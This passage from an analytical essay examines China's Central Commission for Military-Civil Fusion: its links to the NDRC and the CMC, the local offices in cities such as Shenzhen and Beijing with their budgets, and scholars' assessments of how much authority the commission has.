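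The government's science plan for 2016–2020 follows the same pattern. Its opening sentence lists the documents it is based on, including the 2016 opinions from the party, the State Council and the CMC, and a joint State Council–CMC plan for developing the economy and defence together. None comes from the commission, which is not very surprising because the planning period began a year before the commission existed. But the list does show that ministries already had a working method for issuing joint instructions. The commission added a top-level body where leaders could agree on them.

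### The defence-industry documents of 2017

The commission's opinions on the defence science industry are the easiest of its documents to trace, though not very far. The commission adopted them in September 2017 along with a five-year plan, which Ito calls China's first for military-civil fusion. Ito mentions the plan alongside a special action plan from the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, which supervises the arms makers. That agency and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were the obvious bodies to carry out both the opinions and the five-year plan.

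Since 2009 the ministry has run a programme that recognises certain industrial clusters as national demonstration bases. A city government applies, the provincial industry department screens the application, and the central authorities make the award and review it every three years. From the beginning the ministry wanted some bases to combine military and civilian production. Under the 2011 rules, a cluster in that category had to get at least 70 percent of its output value from products with a military-civilian character, such as dual-use goods or civilian goods based on military technology.

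Ito finds that the ministry's annual calls for applications labelled the category "military-civil combination" until 2015 and "military-civil fusion" in 2016 and 2017. The ministry issued no call in 2018, and in 2019 the category was gone, leaving general headings such as equipment manufacturing, electronics and software.

So the ministry adopted the fusion label before the commission existed and dropped it within two years of the commission's opinions. It was not necessarily defying the commission, since a cluster that makes military electronics could presumably apply under electronics, and officials elsewhere were dropping the term at about the same time. But the timing of the programme's changes does not match that of the commission's actions, and few if any of the changes appear to have required the 2017 opinions.

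### The Office and the NDRC

Online reference pages list four bureaus in the Office: a secretariat that also handles personnel, and one bureau each for strategic planning, coordination, and policy and regulation. They also list a promotion centre for military-civil fusion. This structure is plausible for an office that drafts plans and follows up with other agencies, but the pages give no source for it, and no official Chinese description of the Office's structure had turned up by early December 2026.

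According to the same pages, the Office took over an entire NDRC department in 2017, and the NDRC set it up again in early 2019. The department, whose name is usually translated as the Department of Economic and Defence Coordination, was responsible for fitting defence needs into economic planning. If this is right, it is the best available clue to how the Office and the State Council share the work.

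The evidence for the merger is poor. The pages cite an interview with the department's director, Wang Shunian, from May 2015, twenty months before the Politburo created the commission. The interview is evidence that the department existed and that Wang ran it, but not of what happened to it later. Wang is also listed, without a source, as a deputy director of the Office, which would fit a transfer of staff.

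The NDRC's *National Development and Reform Commission Budget (2017)*, published in April 2017, three months after the Central Commission's founding, still lists strategies and plans for the coordinated development of the economy and national defence among the NDRC's duties. It also lists economic mobilisation, meaning preparations to turn the civilian economy to military needs, and the practical work of the National Defence Mobilisation Commission. The NDRC compiled this list from rules going back to 2008, so it may not reflect a transfer that was already under way.

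The return is better documented, though not its date. The reference pages cite a report by The Paper, a Shanghai news site, accessed in May 2019. Its headline says that the number of NDRC departments rose from 24 to 26, but doesn't name the new ones. The department existed by December 2020, when the US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020) listed it under Lian Weiliang, an NDRC vice-chairman. Lian also oversaw fiscal and financial affairs and economic reform, and dealt with the NDRC's research centre on defence mobilisation.

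The Office's address is another hint that the merger took place. The reference pages list it as 38 Yuetan South Street in Beijing, which is also the NDRC's address in the Business Council's directory. The department's staff may have changed employers in 2017 but stayed in the same building.

If the change happened, the provinces did not copy it at once. In 2018, Shaanxi's development and reform commission (陕西省发展和改革委员会), the NDRC's counterpart in a province with a large arms industry, still had a division for economic and defence coordination. The division was also the province's office for economic mobilisation and for equipment mobilisation. Shaanxi expected a general reorganisation to change the provincial commission's duties and internal divisions in 2019.

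If both steps took place, the most likely reason for the return is that the Office could not do the NDRC's job from outside. In September 2017 the commission had discussed draft rules for building defence requirements into civilian projects, and somebody has to apply such rules when a particular railway or port comes up for approval. A party office can insist on the principle, but the NDRC examines major construction projects and allocates central construction funds.

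The work is certainly back with the economic planners in at least one place, Chongqing. The 2026 budget of the city's development and reform commission (重庆市发展和改革委员会) lists the commission as responsible, together with other departments, for drafting strategies and plans for the coordinated development of the economy and defence, and for coordinating major issues. The wording is almost the same as in the NDRC's 2017 list.

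### The military side

Three parts of the CMC do most of the military side's work. The Equipment Development Department manages weapons procurement, the Logistic Support Department handles supplies and services, and the Science and Technology Commission guides defence research. All three date from the 2016 reorganisation.

The procurement department has produced the most visible results. It runs a website that publishes the PLA's weapons and equipment needs. Its predecessor launched the site in January 2015 as the first authorised clearing house for such notices. According to Lafferty, the army opened more than 1,000 projects to competitive bidding in 2016 and again in 2017, and hoped to double that number by 2020. One of the department's bureaus also publishes catalogues of declassified defence patents so that civilian institutes and contractors can avoid paying for the same research again.

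The army has hired contractors for barracks maintenance, heating, power supply and cleaning. Lafferty found that this was already common in cities and spreading to more remote areas. The document on military logistics that the commission adopted in September 2017 therefore extended a practice the army had already accepted, at least for simple services.

The CMC has its own Scientific Research Steering Committee, which became publicly known in July 2017, a month after the commission's first meeting. The committee deals with research for the armed forces and, as a CMC body, has no authority over civilian ministries. The commission also deals with civilian agencies, and it covers logistics, infrastructure and industry as well as research. A project that needed both a military laboratory and a civilian university might concern both bodies, but there is no public account of how they divide such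 cases.

The military and civilian authorities have redrawn their responsibilities most clearly in defence mobilisation. Chang (2024), in *National Defense Mobilization*, reports that local governments have taken over administrative work that the PLA used to do, and that both they and the State Council now have more substantial duties. The military's role in guiding civilian agencies seems to have grown at the same time. Advocates of military-civil fusion wanted a similar arrangement, in which the army states its needs and civilian officials meet them. But Chang attributes the change to the continuing reform of the military, not to the commission.

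### Local commissions and their offices

Of the commission's instructions, the June 2017 guideline on creating local bodies has had the most visible results. Provinces and cities set up party commissions with their own offices, and some of those offices publish budgets.

Local leaders organised the work in different ways. Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province, placed its commission's office inside the municipal development and reform commission, according to the city's rules of March 2019. Planners there presumably handled military-civil fusion alongside their other work. In Beijing, the office is a separate party department with its own budget.

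Shenzhen combined the most functions in one office. Its military-civil fusion office (中共深圳市委军民融合发展委员会办公室) handles the daily business of the city's commission and coordinates the policy across the city. It is also the city's defence-industry, defence mobilisation and civil air defence office. It has five divisions and a development centre with four departments of its own, a layout similar to the one reported for the central Office.

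Of the two separate offices, Beijing's (中共北京市委军民融合发展委员会办公室) expected revenue of 91.5 million yuan in its 2026 budget, down 47 percent from 172.8 million a year earlier, and gave lower project funding as the main reason. Shenzhen's office planned to spend 168.3 million yuan in its 2026 budget, up 20.9 percent, because of new special tasks and carried-over projects funded by higher levels of government.

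Two cities are too few to show a national trend, and Shenzhen's figure includes civil air defence. Still, if a central plan set the level of local effort, one office would be unlikely to lose almost half its money while another gained a fifth. Local finances and local projects probably explain more of the difference than central planning does.

Shenzhen's accounts also show that its local office gives companies about 113 million yuan in subsidies, two-thirds of its money. The office withholds the name and purpose of one project, worth about 4 million yuan, because they are classified. It states its goals for the year in the newer official vocabulary, including "strategic capabilities in emerging fields" and a two-way pull between new productive forces and new combat power, but keeps the old term in its name. It traces its instructions to the party's central leadership and to the provincial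 and city party committees, without mentioning the central commission.

A local office belongs to the local party committee, whose leaders control its staff and are concerned with the city's growth and employment. The central commission can give the office guidance, but local officials decide its budget and promotions.

### How much authority it has

Ito describes the commission as very powerful, with the right to decide and coordinate important policy and to guide and command local organisations. Local governments had been setting up military-civil fusion parks since the 1990s without unified national leadership, and Ito sees the commission as Xi's way of imposing that leadership. American policy has relied on a similar view. The visa and investment restrictions of 2020 made most sense if Beijing could draw a civilian company or university into military work whenever it chose.

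The local offices are good evidence for this view. The commission asked for them, they appeared even in a city like Nantong, and at least two were still working in 2026, long after the policy's name had disappeared from national plans. Few other changes can be traced so directly to one of the commission's meetings. But creating an office is one of the easier things Xi can ask of local officials, because it brings them posts and possibly money, and takes no contracts away from powerful companies.

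Lafferty, whose chapter covers only the commission's first three meetings, takes a middle position. The commission can issue concrete guidance, push agencies to cooperate and insist on common goals more credibly than anything before it, but none of the older management problems had "melted away". Many institutions with different functions still had to carry out the policy, and the leadership seemed to expect them to obey without admitting that this might go against their interests.

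The complaints that Lafferty collected from Chinese analysts show why rank alone might not be enough. Some officials waited for their superiors to solve every difficulty, while others counted any contact between soldiers and civilians as a success and did no more. Arms companies with long experience of selling to civilian customers willingly continued, but made little effort to bring civilian suppliers into their own work. In all these cases, an order from Xi can produce a plan or a meeting, but it is much less likely to make a state arms company look for a competitor.

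*Can “China Model” Compete?* (Lim, 2021) gives a less favourable assessment. Drawing on an original dataset of policy documents, Lim found that the leadership had mobilised political, administrative and economic resources on a broad front, but that the results fell far short of the original hope of more competition and cooperation between defence and private firms. The prospects for better technology also remained unclear. Policy documents are a better guide to what officials attempted than to what companies did, and Lim was writing only four years after the commission's founding. But Xi was still pressing for better civil-military coordination in March 2025, so the difficulty had evidently persisted.

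Lim's conclusion concerns the whole policy, so it would be unfair to blame the commission for all of it. It would probably also be a mistake to treat every advance in Chinese dual-use technology since 2017 as proof of the commission's authority. The government's science plan credits joint military and civilian work with the BeiDou navigation system, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and a quantum communications satellite, all of which came before the commission. The PLA's procurement website and its use of contractors are also older than the commission.

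The commission looks strong at setting the agenda and getting other bodies to organise around it, but weaker at changing what those bodies want. The hardest test of its authority would be imposing a settlement on a ministry and a CMC department that both refused to give way. No such case is publicly known, and even if one came to light, it might be difficult to tell whether the commission or Xi himself had settled the dispute.
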